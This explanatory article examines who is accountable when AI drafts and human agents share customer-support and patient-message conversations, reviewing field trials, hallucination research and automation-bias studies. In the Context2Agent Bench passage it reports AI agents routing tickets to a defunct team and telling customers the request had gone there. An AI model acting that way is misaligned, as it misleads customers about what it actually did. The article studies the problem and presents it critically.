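# Accountability when human agents and AI drafts are blended in one conversation

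## How does one conversation come to have both human and AI authors?

For most of the history of customer support, a person wrote each reply or picked it from a set of templates. Many companies now use AI language models to write some or all of what customers read. Support workers still check AI drafts, take over chats that software began, and send text they did not write under their own names. Some hospitals answer patients' messages in much the same way, with a clinician approving a draft. Customers and patients usually cannot tell which words came from a person, and when a reply is wrong, it can be hard to say who should be held accountable.

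The customer service industry distinguishes agent-assist software from AI agents. Hu and Downie (2024), in *What is agent assist?*, describe agent-assist as technology that gives support workers relevant information during a conversation, whereas an AI agent completes tasks on its own. An agent-assist tool typically suggests a reply to the human worker (the "agent" in its name), who decides what to send. An AI agent writes to the customer itself and may also take actions such as issuing a refund.

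### The path of one message

Suppose a customer asks an online electronics shop whether he can return an opened laptop after 20 days. The shop's policy allows 14 days for opened electronics, so the right answer is no. But the support worker's screen shows an AI draft with the opposite answer, that the shop accepts returns within 30 days.

Before the model writes anything, other software collects material for it. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank does this for its AI agents. At every turn the model receives instructions on conduct and compliance, step-by-step procedures adapted from those Nubank's human staff follow, reply templates, descriptions of the tools it can use to look up customer data, and a running record of what it has gathered so far. For the laptop, the useful material would be the returns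 policy and the order record, with the date and the product category. If the search misses the page on opened electronics, the model never receives the 14-day figure.

The software company Zendesk sells a drafting tool called auto assist. According to Zendesk's *About auto assist*, the tool relies first on procedures that the company using it has set up, along with any relevant help articles. If it finds neither, it uses similar tickets (records of individual customer requests) that workers have already solved. Old tickets show how people handled a problem, but they also preserve answers based on rules the company has since changed.

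The model then generates the text, which the tool may or may not show to the worker. A company can set auto assist to hold back drafts whose confidence score falls below a threshold. The score partly reflects whether the draft draws on retrieved knowledge and avoids invented information. The company can also tag certain tickets so that drafts appear regardless of their score. The draft replaces the box where the worker normally types, so a worker who prefers to write from scratch must first dismiss it. For the first reply in a ticket, Zendesk has also offered a version that pre-fills the typing box with a reply the worker can send unedited.

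Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets* states that a worker can approve, edit or dismiss a suggested reply. After three dismissals, the tool stops making suggestions in that conversation. Most actions that change data, such as refunds, also need the worker's approval, though an administrator can let some low-risk actions run automatically. The contact-centre software Webex offers a similar choice, with the instruction: "Always review each suggestion carefully before using it."

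Workers can review a draft more carefully when the screen shows its sources. Each Webex suggestion links to the article or document behind it. Zendesk shows sources only to workers who have permission to see them, and only when the draft came from certain kinds of source. Zendesk tells administrators that the tool may even base a draft on a restricted internal article that the worker reviewing it cannot open. A worker at the electronics shop might therefore see a confidently worded sentence about 30 days and have no way, in that window, to find out where the number came from. She would have to know the policy already or search for it, probably while other customers waited.

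If she clicks "approve", the reply goes out under her name and the software makes a record. Zendesk (2026) began showing approved suggestions in its ticket log only on 5 February 2026. According to Zendesk's documentation, the log entry holds the text of the approved suggestion and the name of the worker who approved it, and users have to switch to a separate view to see it. A product manager had told customers in January, in Zendesk's *Agent feedback in Copilot auto assist*, that the logs would also show what workers edited. Nubank keeps a fuller record for its AI agents. Gupta and colleagues report that it logs the inputs and outputs of every tool call. Somebody reconstructing an error from only a name and an approved text can tell that the worker accepted the 30-day claim, but not whether she read it or which page it came from.

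### Why a draft can be fluent and false

A language model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. It learns fluent phrasing very well this way, but no pattern reveals an arbitrary fact such as one shop's deadline for opened laptops. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that errors on such facts follow from the training method itself, even if the training text contains no mistakes. They showed that a model's error rate in writing valid statements is at least roughly double its error rate in the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to judge their models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average,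 while admitting ignorance earns zero. "Within 30 days" is a good guess because plenty of shops have that rule.

Giving the model the company's documents helps, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the reward for guessing remains whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when the documents lack the answer. The researchers had seven AI models each build a support AI agent from a fictional company's documents, then tested the agents on simulated tickets. In one version of the documents, they deleted the clause that named the team in charge of a certain type of request, so the correct response was to leave the team field alone or hand the customer to a person. The AI agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket. They sent the requests to a team whose name remained only in a note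 marked as no longer applicable, and told the customer that the request had gone there.

Outdated pages cause a related problem. Search software commonly ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question, and an old policy is about as close as its replacement. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60, where both versions match the customer's question almost equally well. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly unaided and added a single outdated document. With no instruction to trust it, the document overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% of those from a Qwen model. The figures rose to 66% and 75% with an instruction to follow it. Outdated documents also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical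 answers from the much stronger GPT-5.5.

The shop's position is probably worse than those figures suggest. Ahmed and his co-authors counted only cases in which the model already knew the right answer. A model is unlikely to know one retailer's rule for opened electronics, so it would have no correct answer to weigh against an outdated page. Their results also suggest a simple precaution, which is to state in the prompt when the old evidence stopped applying. With that statement, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, although dates alone had made little difference.

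Training a model to keep to its evidence reduces unsupported statements but doesn't eliminate them. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), the best version of a customer-support model still made unsupported claims in 8.6% of its text answers. An unsupported claim can be true, so the share of false answers may be lower. An AI agent can also fail when it already has the rule it needs, which was the case for most failures in the tests by Devanathan and colleagues.

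### Who writes, who sends and who can stop a message

Whether anybody gets the chance to catch the 30-day error before the customer reads it depends on how the company has arranged the work.

| Arrangement | Who writes | Who sends | Who can stop a message | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, a person sends | A language model, sometimes with the worker's edits | The support worker | The worker, before it goes out | A reply from the worker |
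| AI sends, a person supervises | An AI agent, until a worker steps in | The AI agent | The worker can take over, usually after some messages have gone out | A chat whose author may be unclear |
| AI starts, a person takes over | A chatbot or AI agent first, a worker later | Each sends its own messages | Nobody before the handover; the worker after it | Often a single chat window |
| A person writes, AI rewrites or translates | The worker, then a language model | The worker | The worker, if able to judge the result | A reply from the worker in altered words or another language |
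| A person works behind an AI persona | The worker | The worker, under the software's name | The worker | What looks like a chatbot |

One conversation can contain text produced in several ways. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early 2024 trial of AI suggestions for support workers on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. Customers began with a chatbot, and if it failed to solve the problem, a support worker could take over in the same chat interface. Some workers had AI suggestions that only they could see, which they could send with a single click, copy and revise, or ignore. They sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they revised them. A customer rereading such a chat might see chatbot text, AI text that a worker approved and text that a worker typed, with nothing to distinguish the last two.

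In August 2024 Taobao tried supervised AI, in which the AI agent writes to the customer while a person monitors. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report that the company limited it to standard requests, less than a tenth of all chats. Each of these chats had an assigned worker, who could watch it through a special interface and remained responsible for completing the service. Since workers could not watch everything, one algorithm checked for signs of frustration and another for requests that had moved beyond what the AI agent could handle. Either could trigger an escalation, which handed the chat over to the worker. Workers could also step in on their own judgement.

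A sample chat from that trial shows that customers may get little sign of the change from AI to human. The customer had paid 653 and received a refund of only 598. The AI agent handled the first three rounds and replied that the refund had gone through without any issue. A worker then took over, found a service fee that the refund claim had left out, and returned the rest of the money. Both addressed the customer as "Dear", and no message mentioned that the author had changed. The worker corrected the mistake only after the customer had read it, whereas a worker who reviews drafts can catch such a mistake before the message is sent.

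When a message is translated automatically, AI produces the final text after the human has checked the draft. With Zendesk's translation feature on, a worker reads and edits the draft in her own language, and the customer receives the approved message in his. She can preview the translation, but that is little help if she can't read it. SearchUnify's *Agent Helper Actions* covers translation of a worker's own draft and requires a thorough review when the matter is sensitive. Rewriting tools raise a milder version of the problem, since a worker who asks for a friendlier or shorter text may get one that leaves out a condition, such as "unopened".

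When a person works behind an AI persona, the customer thinks software is answering, but a human being is reading every word. This is the reverse of the usual confusion, in which the customer mistakes software for a person. Disclosure rules determine whether a company has to tell customers who or what they are talking to.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the worker approves the laptop draft, the customer sends the laptop back and the shop refuses the refund. "Who was responsible?" can then mean four different questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

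A cause of an error is anything without which the error would not have happened. The model generated the sentence, the worker let it through, and perhaps a colleague had left an old returns page in the knowledge base. All of these can be causes of the same error. Software can cause an error, but only people and organisations can be answerable for one, which means having a duty to explain what went wrong and put it right. Companies assign this duty when they design the work. Alibaba left it with the supervising worker, and Zendesk tells workers that auto assist sends replies "under your name". A worker can therefore be answerable for a statement that she didn't write and had no good way to check.

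Legal liability means that a court or regulator can make someone pay compensation, honour a promise or accept a penalty. It depends on rules about contracts, employment and fault, so the shop might owe the customer money even if nobody there was careless. Blame is the judgement that customers, managers and colleagues form about who deserves criticism. It requires no rules and tends to fall on whoever is visible. The customer sees the worker's name on the reply, and a manager who opens the log finds the same name beside the approved text, but neither record shows who left the old returns page in place.

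## What do support workers do with AI drafts?

The support worker at the electronics shop can send the 30-day draft, rewrite it or ignore it. Three large field studies of workers who had that choice all found that AI suggestions made workers faster and that newer or weaker workers gained the most. There is much less evidence that customers got better answers, and none of the studies measured how many wrong drafts reached a customer.

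### Used in a fifth of chats, mostly unedited

The most detailed evidence comes from the early 2024 trial on Taobao that Ni and colleagues describe. Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen support workers access to an AI assistant and left another 3,045 without it. All 5,940 had been in the job less than a year. The data cover about 2.56 million chats over four weeks before the trial and the four weeks of the trial. Most of the work concerned refunds, and a worker starting a new chat typically had two or three open at once. The assistant offered a short diagnosis of the customer's problem and a short proposal for the next step.

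Workers used an AI draft in only 21.5% of chats, sending it unedited in 17.1% and editing it first in 4.4%. Averaging each worker's daily rates instead gives 21.9% unedited and 7.0% edited, a ratio of about three to one. Of the workers with access, 17.9% never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat. Over the four weeks, unedited sends became steadily more common, while edited sends stayed roughly flat.

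Less experienced workers used drafts more, as did workers with lower customer ratings before the trial. In the chat logs, draft use fell by about 0.6 of a percentage point for each extra chat a worker had open. But when Alibaba surveyed workers anonymously five months later, two-thirds of the 834 who replied said they tended to follow the assistant at peak hours or under a heavy workload. Just over half said they followed it in complex cases, and 28% in simple ones. Both findings may be true, because a busy hour is not quite the same as an extra open chat, and habits may have changed in five months. If the survey is right, workers rely on drafts more when they have less time to check them.

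### The effect of access and the effect of use

Comparing chats in which workers used a draft with chats in which they didn't would be misleading. If a worker used drafts mainly for easy refunds, for example, the drafts would look better than they are. Random assignment avoids this problem because researchers can compare all workers with access to the assistant, including those who ignored it, with all workers without access. The difference, called the intention-to-treat effect, is the change a manager can expect from switching the tool on.

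Having access to drafts has a smaller effect than using them, because the average for access includes chats in which nobody used a draft. Access raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and the share of chats in which workers used a draft by 22.8 percentage points. Dividing 0.042 by 0.228 gives 0.184 points, the estimated effect of going from never using drafts to using them in every chat. This is a "local average treatment effect", meaning that it applies only to workers who used drafts because they were given access. It might not hold for those who ignored them.

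The division works only if access to the assistant has no effect on workers who never use it. Ni and colleagues checked this and found no significant change in these workers' speed, ratings or repeat contacts.

| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
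| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | 0.042 higher | 0.184 higher |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | 1.2 points lower | 5.4 points lower |
| Chats followed by a repeat contact on the same problem within three days | 38% | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Access saved about three seconds in identifying the problem and about five seconds over a chat of nearly eight minutes. Customers were slightly happier, but they came back with the same problem just as often.

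Ratings can rise because the conversation went better, even if the problem stays unsolved. Ni and colleagues plausibly attribute this to Alibaba's rules on what workers could do for customers, which stayed the same throughout the trial. A draft could help a worker understand a request and reply sooner, but it couldn't authorise a refund that the rules didn't allow. Customers also rated only about 15% of chats.

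When workers used the assistant, customers also wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and replied more often with brief messages such as "okay". The researchers take this as a sign that workers were playing a more active part, and they may well be right. But a worker would need a photo or a detailed account to notice that the AI has got the problem wrong. A customer who sees a confident proposal in the first half-minute may also simply agree to it.

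### Why the best workers' service got worse

The averages combine very different effects on different workers. Ni and colleagues divided the workers into five equal groups by their ratings before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest group. In the highest group, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, raised the share of dissatisfied ratings by 7 percentage points and slightly increased repeat contacts within three days. The highest group still had better ratings than the lowest during the trial, at 3.85 against 2.98. All the workers had less than a year's experience, so the highest group were the best of the recent recruits, and the result doesn't show that AI drafts harm experts.

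The data offer little evidence that the top workers had started trusting bad drafts. They used drafts in 18.3% of chats, compared with 39.3% for the lowest group, and were about as selective in choosing them. The assistant also did not misidentify the problem noticeably more often in their chats.

Problems appeared later in the conversation. Top workers spent about 27% more time in other customers' chats when they used the assistant, although this estimate is statistically weak. Their replies slowed by 9%, and more of their customers returned within ten minutes of the chat ending. About half of their switches were to chats in the opening stage. It seems that the AI helped workers get one customer's request moving quickly, and they then left that customer waiting while they helped another.

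Pay might have encouraged this. Wang and colleagues, who studied the later supervised AI trial on Taobao, report that the platform paid its support workers by the piece, which rewards moving on to the next customer. If the same scheme applied in early 2024, one would expect top workers with the assistant to have handled more chats than top workers without it, but any difference was too small to detect. The researchers say their evidence is consistent with disrupted workflow but don't claim to have proven the cause. If they are right, even a fully correct draft can make service worse.

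### Technical support and online chat

Taobao's chats are short and fairly standard. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examines technical support at a large American software company, where a chat lasted about 40 minutes and workers spent much of that time finding out what was wrong. It followed 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, across 3 million chats. An AI assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Its supplier had trained it on past conversations and labelled those handled by the company's top performers.

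The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 workers received it during the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in workers' results after they received it with the results of colleagues who didn't have it yet. Managers decided who got it first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, though a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

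Access to AI drafts raised the number of problems a worker resolved per hour by 15%. Nearly all of the gain came from workers finishing chats faster and handling more of them at once. The share of chats that ended in a resolution rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from no change, and customer satisfaction in surveys stayed flat. But the tone of customers' messages improved substantially, by 0.18 points on a scale from -1 to 1, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter.

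Ratings rose at Taobao, but at the software company satisfaction scores did not change and only the tone improved. In the main estimates for both companies, workers finished conversations faster but did not clearly solve a larger share of the problems.

Workers at the software company followed 38% of the AI's suggestions on average, and the middle half of them followed between 23% and 50%. This figure isn't comparable with Taobao's because it is a share of suggestions rather than chats, and because it counts a suggestion as followed if the worker either copied it or typed something very similar. A worker who read the suggestion, agreed and retyped it looks the same in these data as one who pasted it in without reading it.

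Workers followed more of the suggestions over time, just as workers at Taobao sent more drafts unedited. Those with more than a year in the job followed 30% of suggestions at first, compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but caught up within five months. The most skilled workers increased their use of suggestions as quickly as anyone, even though their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly once they had the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI may have distracted these workers, or that they settled for an adequate suggestion instead of taking time to write a better one. They say workers may have relied on the AI too much.

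Some evidence suggests, however, that workers learn from following drafts. The assistant occasionally broke down for minutes or hours, and workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster during these outages than they had before getting it. Those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved the most, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no gain. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare, and they measure only speed, so they don't show whether workers had learned the right answers.

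The third study, Zhang and Narayandas's *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, published in 2026, covers 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations. The company switched on the assistant for different workers on different dates during 2021, and nothing about the workers predicted when they got it, according to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that workers with AI suggestions replied 22% faster. They also sent more messages, and their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions when a language model classified them. For a hypothetical worker on the first day of the job, the estimated cut in response time was about 70%.

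Customer sentiment improved overall, but in the breakdown by experience, the improvement was statistically clear only for workers with less than about 190 days in the job. These estimates measure the effect of having access to the assistant, not how often workers followed or changed its suggestions.

In the study, customers complaining again about a recurring problem, such as repeated delivery failures, got quicker replies but were hardly any happier. Better wording could not fix the deliveries, much as better drafts at Taobao could not change the refund rules. When a chatbot had failed before the worker took over, a very fast reply made customers suspect that they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood. They were using speed to judge who had written to them, and they could be wrong, because a person was now reading and sending every message.

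### The extra work of correcting the tool

A tool can raise average speed without saving effort at every step. Qin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative’s Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed call-centre workers in China who used an AI assistant during phone calls. Mitchell (2025) reports in *The Hidden Downsides of Contact Center Agent-Assist Technology* that the assistant's live transcription often froze after the first ten minutes. It also got phone numbers and addresses wrong so regularly that workers kept correcting them by hand. CX Today's *Contact Center AI Assistants Are Introducing New Inefficiencies & Burdens, Finds Study* adds that a feature meant to detect callers' emotions reacted mostly to volume, so it often classed ordinary speech as negative.

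The interviews revealed three burdens. Workers had to learn ways around the tool's recurrent mistakes and put up with unneeded suggestions that irritated them and distracted them from the caller. They also spent time checking that the AI's output followed company policy, which is the burden closest to reviewing a written draft. The worker at the electronics shop would be doing the same job if she stopped to look up the rule on opened laptops, but a measure of chats per hour wouldn't recognize that work.

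This was a small study of phone work, so it can't show how common these burdens are among people who review written replies. Mitchell's account also appeared in a post sponsored by Cyara, a company that sells software for testing agent-assist tools. Still, some of the same unease appeared in Alibaba's survey of Taobao workers, where 35 of the highest-ranked workers added comments and about half of them raised concerns about accuracy. Even so, 78% of the lower-ranked workers and 68% of the highest-ranked agreed that the tool made their service faster.

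How workers feel about the AI may also depend on their other duties. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas studied a meal delivery company and found that AI improved the mood of workers who handled only chats but worsened the mood of those who also covered other channels. They suggest that working with the AI in chat changed what the second group compared the rest of their work with.

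### Did wrong drafts reach customers?

Workers could be sending many drafts unedited because the drafts are good enough or because they aren't reading them properly. The rise at Taobao fits both explanations, since workers might have been learning which drafts to trust or growing careless. To tell which, someone has to check the drafts against the company's policy and the customer's order.

None of the three field studies measured how much incorrect AI text the workers stopped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that incorrect text is less likely to reach customers when the worker makes the final decision, which is reasonable, but they didn't measure it.

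The appendices to the Taobao trial contain the closest thing to a measurement of whether workers use drafts less often when the AI seems to have misread the problem. Workers have to record the type of problem, such as a refund or an exchange, at the end of each chat. Ni and colleagues used keywords to infer which type the AI had suggested, then compared the two. Workers used the draft in 22.8% of chats when the types matched and 19.1% when they didn't. This small difference was similar among the best-rated workers (4.2 percentage points) and the worst-rated (3.4 points).

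A mismatch on this measure doesn't prove an error. A harmless opener such as "How may I help you?" counted as a mismatch unless it was the customer's first contact, and so did the 7% of suggestions that the keywords couldn't classify. A match is even weaker evidence that a draft was correct. The draft that gave the laptop's owner 30 days would count as a match, because both the AI and the worker would file the case under refunds. Workers also chose the category after seeing the AI's diagnosis, which may have influenced their choice.

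According to the same appendices, which cover about 74,000 chats, workers took an average of roughly 6 to 8 seconds to decide on a suggestion, depending on their performance group. That is enough time to read a line or two, and perhaps enough for a worker who already knows the rule, but it leaves little time to open a policy page and find the paragraph on opened electronics. The best workers took no longer than the others, despite their doubts about accuracy.

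Ratings and repeat contacts would miss many of the errors that matter. A customer who is wrongly told that he can return his laptop may give the chat five stars. He discovers the error when the shop refuses the refund, quite possibly more than three days later, when a new complaint no longer counts as a repeat contact. The opposite mistake is even harder to detect. If a worker sends a draft that wrongly denies a refund, the customer may believe it and never write again, and the company will count the problem as solved.

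Average ratings can also hide many wrong answers. During the trial, Taobao's workers sent unedited drafts in roughly 93,000 chats. If 1% of those chats contained a false statement about what the customer was owed, about 930 customers would have been misinformed. Those chats would make up fewer than two in every thousand handled by workers with the assistant, so the average rating would hardly change.

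The assistants in all three studies date from between 2020 and early 2024, and current models are far more capable. Workers at a company that introduced one today would probably see fewer wrong drafts, but they would also get less practice at catching errors, and a run of good drafts could lead them to check less closely. Researchers have tested more directly how well people catch errors by giving drafts with known mistakes to clinicians who reply to patients.

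## How often do wrong drafts get past the person who sends them, and why?

The most direct test is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained a serious error. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians left two-thirds of the wrong drafts uncorrected on average. Their catch rate, the share of wrong drafts corrected or rejected before sending, was therefore about one in three.

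Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only one physician dealt with all four errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with each one.

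Some of the physicians who missed an error had edited the draft that contained it. For each wrong draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and seven to nine sent the text unchanged, so four to eight must have changed something else and left the mistake in. A company that treats an edit as proof of careful reading would count those replies as properly reviewed.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. These answers are a poor guide to how well people check drafts, because an error that a reviewer hasn't noticed can't lower her opinion of the tool.

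The study included only twenty physicians, all from one region, and they were writing to fictitious patients. In their own clinics, they might check more carefully because a mistake could hurt somebody, or less carefully because many other messages are waiting. The catch rate alone doesn't show how many of them would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft.

Of the four errors, the old vaccination advice is most like the laptop draft that promised 30 days. Both confidently state a plausible rule, and only a reviewer who knows the current rule has reason to object. The blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts are different because every sentence in them may be true, and the reviewer has to notice that a warning is missing.

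### Most drafts in hospitals go unused

Staff at hospitals that have tried these tools with real patients have usually ignored most of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the software logs of 75 health workers at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The workers used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to read. The drafts still shortened the time to a reply by about 7%.

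Other early trials, most of them with the 2023 model GPT-4, look similar. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists one in which 119 nurses, medical assistants and other clinicians used 12% of the drafts, and another in which 162 clinicians used a fifth. In a third, physicians used 17.5%, but only 2.6% of drafts were sent with minimal or no edits. Staff at a Dutch university hospital used drafts much more often, for 58% of messages, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025).

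Even an unused draft takes up some time. In 2023, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues compared 52 physicians in San Diego who had volunteered for an AI drafting tool with 70 colleagues who had not (*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, 2024). Access to drafts increased the time physicians spent reading before they began a reply by 21.8%, from a typical 26 seconds to about 31. Their replies grew 17.9% longer, with no clear change in the time they spent replying. Five extra seconds are not enough to read a hundred-word draft closely, though physicians who chose to start with the draft could keep reading it as they edited.

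In one of their examples, a physician caught a doubtful draft. A patient had written about a sore elbow, and the AI suggested that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening line about the patient's knee and replaced the advice. She wrote that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without a fall or an impact, and that she wanted to examine the elbow first.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) examines how much rewriting AI drafts need, using 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and clinicians at a rural American health system. The researchers had AI models draft replies to samples of the patients' messages and compared these drafts with replies that clinicians had written. The health system never used the models on live messages, so the study estimates editing work rather than observing it.

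The researchers estimate the reduction in editing work as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, R, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. On a set of partly synthetic messages, the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an overall score of 0.26. A clinician would have had to delete about four-fifths of the draft and write more than half of the reply herself.

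Another clinician's reply, used as a draft, scored only 0.24, so clinicians would have rewritten each other's messages about as heavily as they would the AI's. The number of edits doesn't reliably show the number of errors, since many edits reflect taste or a different but equally sound judgement.

Some of the differences go beyond style. In the comparison, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, while three small models with minimal instructions did so in 2% and 5% of their drafts. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% for the clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI suggested that she might need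 to adjust her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

Timothy Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, thinks editing three-quarters of a message may take more effort than writing it. He guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when clinicians change less than 30% of the text. By that standard, many of the clinicians who ignored their drafts made a sensible choice.

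### Choosing a draft and checking it

The simulation and the hospital trials mostly measure different decisions, though they seem to disagree about whether clinicians are too trusting. A clinician first decides whether a draft is worth using and, if she uses it, then has to find any errors in it. The hospital trials' figures on use describe the first decision. In the simulation, Biro and colleagues tested the second by asking physicians to review and edit the drafts.

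*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to observing both. It sampled 1,570 messages from Stanford's patient portal between October 2024 and January 2025. Clinicians used only 132 of the drafts. An AI checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so the first decision, whether to use the draft, filtered out much of the bad text. The errors that were rarer in used drafts were mostly easy to see, such as an incomplete answer, another patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting.

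Subtler errors were slightly more common in the used drafts. These errors included failures to send a patient for more urgent care and missing advice on what to do if symptoms got worse. This fits the finding that physicians overlook omissions, but the evidence is weak. The differences were about one percentage point or less, and the checker found only 36 errors across all the used drafts. The checker was also imperfect, identifying exactly the same errors as a physician in only half of the 100 messages the physician reviewed. The clinicians may also have corrected some of the 36 errors before sending.

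The stage of adoption also matters. Most of the hospital trials tested early drafting systems on staff who were new to them. In 2024, Mass General Brigham reported that physicians found 58% of GPT-4's drafts acceptable without editing and 7% unsafe if left unedited. Drafts have since improved. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. Replies from two newer systems run by a hospital scored higher than drafts from the tool built into its records software, and clinicians expected them to need less editing. The gap was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. If this pattern is general, drafts are improving faster in appeal than in accuracy, and clinicians will accept more of them without a matching fall in errors.

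An experiment with better drafts suggests that people may send most drafts unedited once they find most of them usable. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye doctors in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch and based others on drafts from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They edited 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%) and sent the rest unchanged.

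Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing which had begun as AI drafts. They judged the draft-based answers more accurate and more complete than those written from scratch, and rated 7 of the 144 draft-based answers as harmful, compared with 14 of the others. The answers written from scratch were much shorter, averaging about 90 characters against 335 for the draft-based ones, and the doctors worried about forgetting things. So a high rate of unedited sends doesn't prove that customers or patients are worse off, because that depends on what the same person would have written alone.

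The two bodies of evidence can therefore both be right. Low use has kept many bad drafts away from patients, but that doesn't mean clinicians are good at checking the drafts they accept. This protection will also shrink as clinicians accept more drafts. Support workers may have less of this protection to begin with, since those at Taobao who used a draft usually left it unedited.

### Automation bias

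Researchers have tested some explanations for missed errors directly on reply drafts and have inferred others from tasks such as reading medical images. The role of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, is inferred mainly from those other tasks.

In the clearest experiment, described in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the system. They made the first ten suggestions all correct to give the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

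| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did somewhat better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those ratings right. Sánchez cautions against assuming the effect would be the same size in real clinics. Tools in clinical use are wrong far less often than the study's 12 times in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A paragraph of advice also gives a reader more to disagree with than a rating on a scale does.

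In another trial in the same review, 44 physicians diagnosed written cases with suggestions from a language model, a task closer to reviewing a reply than reading an image is. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. For one group, the suggestions in half the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and this group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but 20 hours weren't enough to prevent the effect.

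The fact that a draft comes from a machine may only partly explain why people accept its mistakes. The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A support worker who accepts the 30-day draft might just as readily have accepted a template from a senior colleague. One difference is that the drafting tool offers her advice in every conversation, before she has formed her own view.

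### Less effort and less attention

A good draft also gives people a reason to do less. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would accept an unsuitable email reply because it was convenient. The 126 participants answered emails on their phones, sometimes by hand and sometimes with AI. Each received a briefing with the facts the reply needed, such as being unavailable on the date of a school reunion. The model, a small one from 2024, did not have the briefing.

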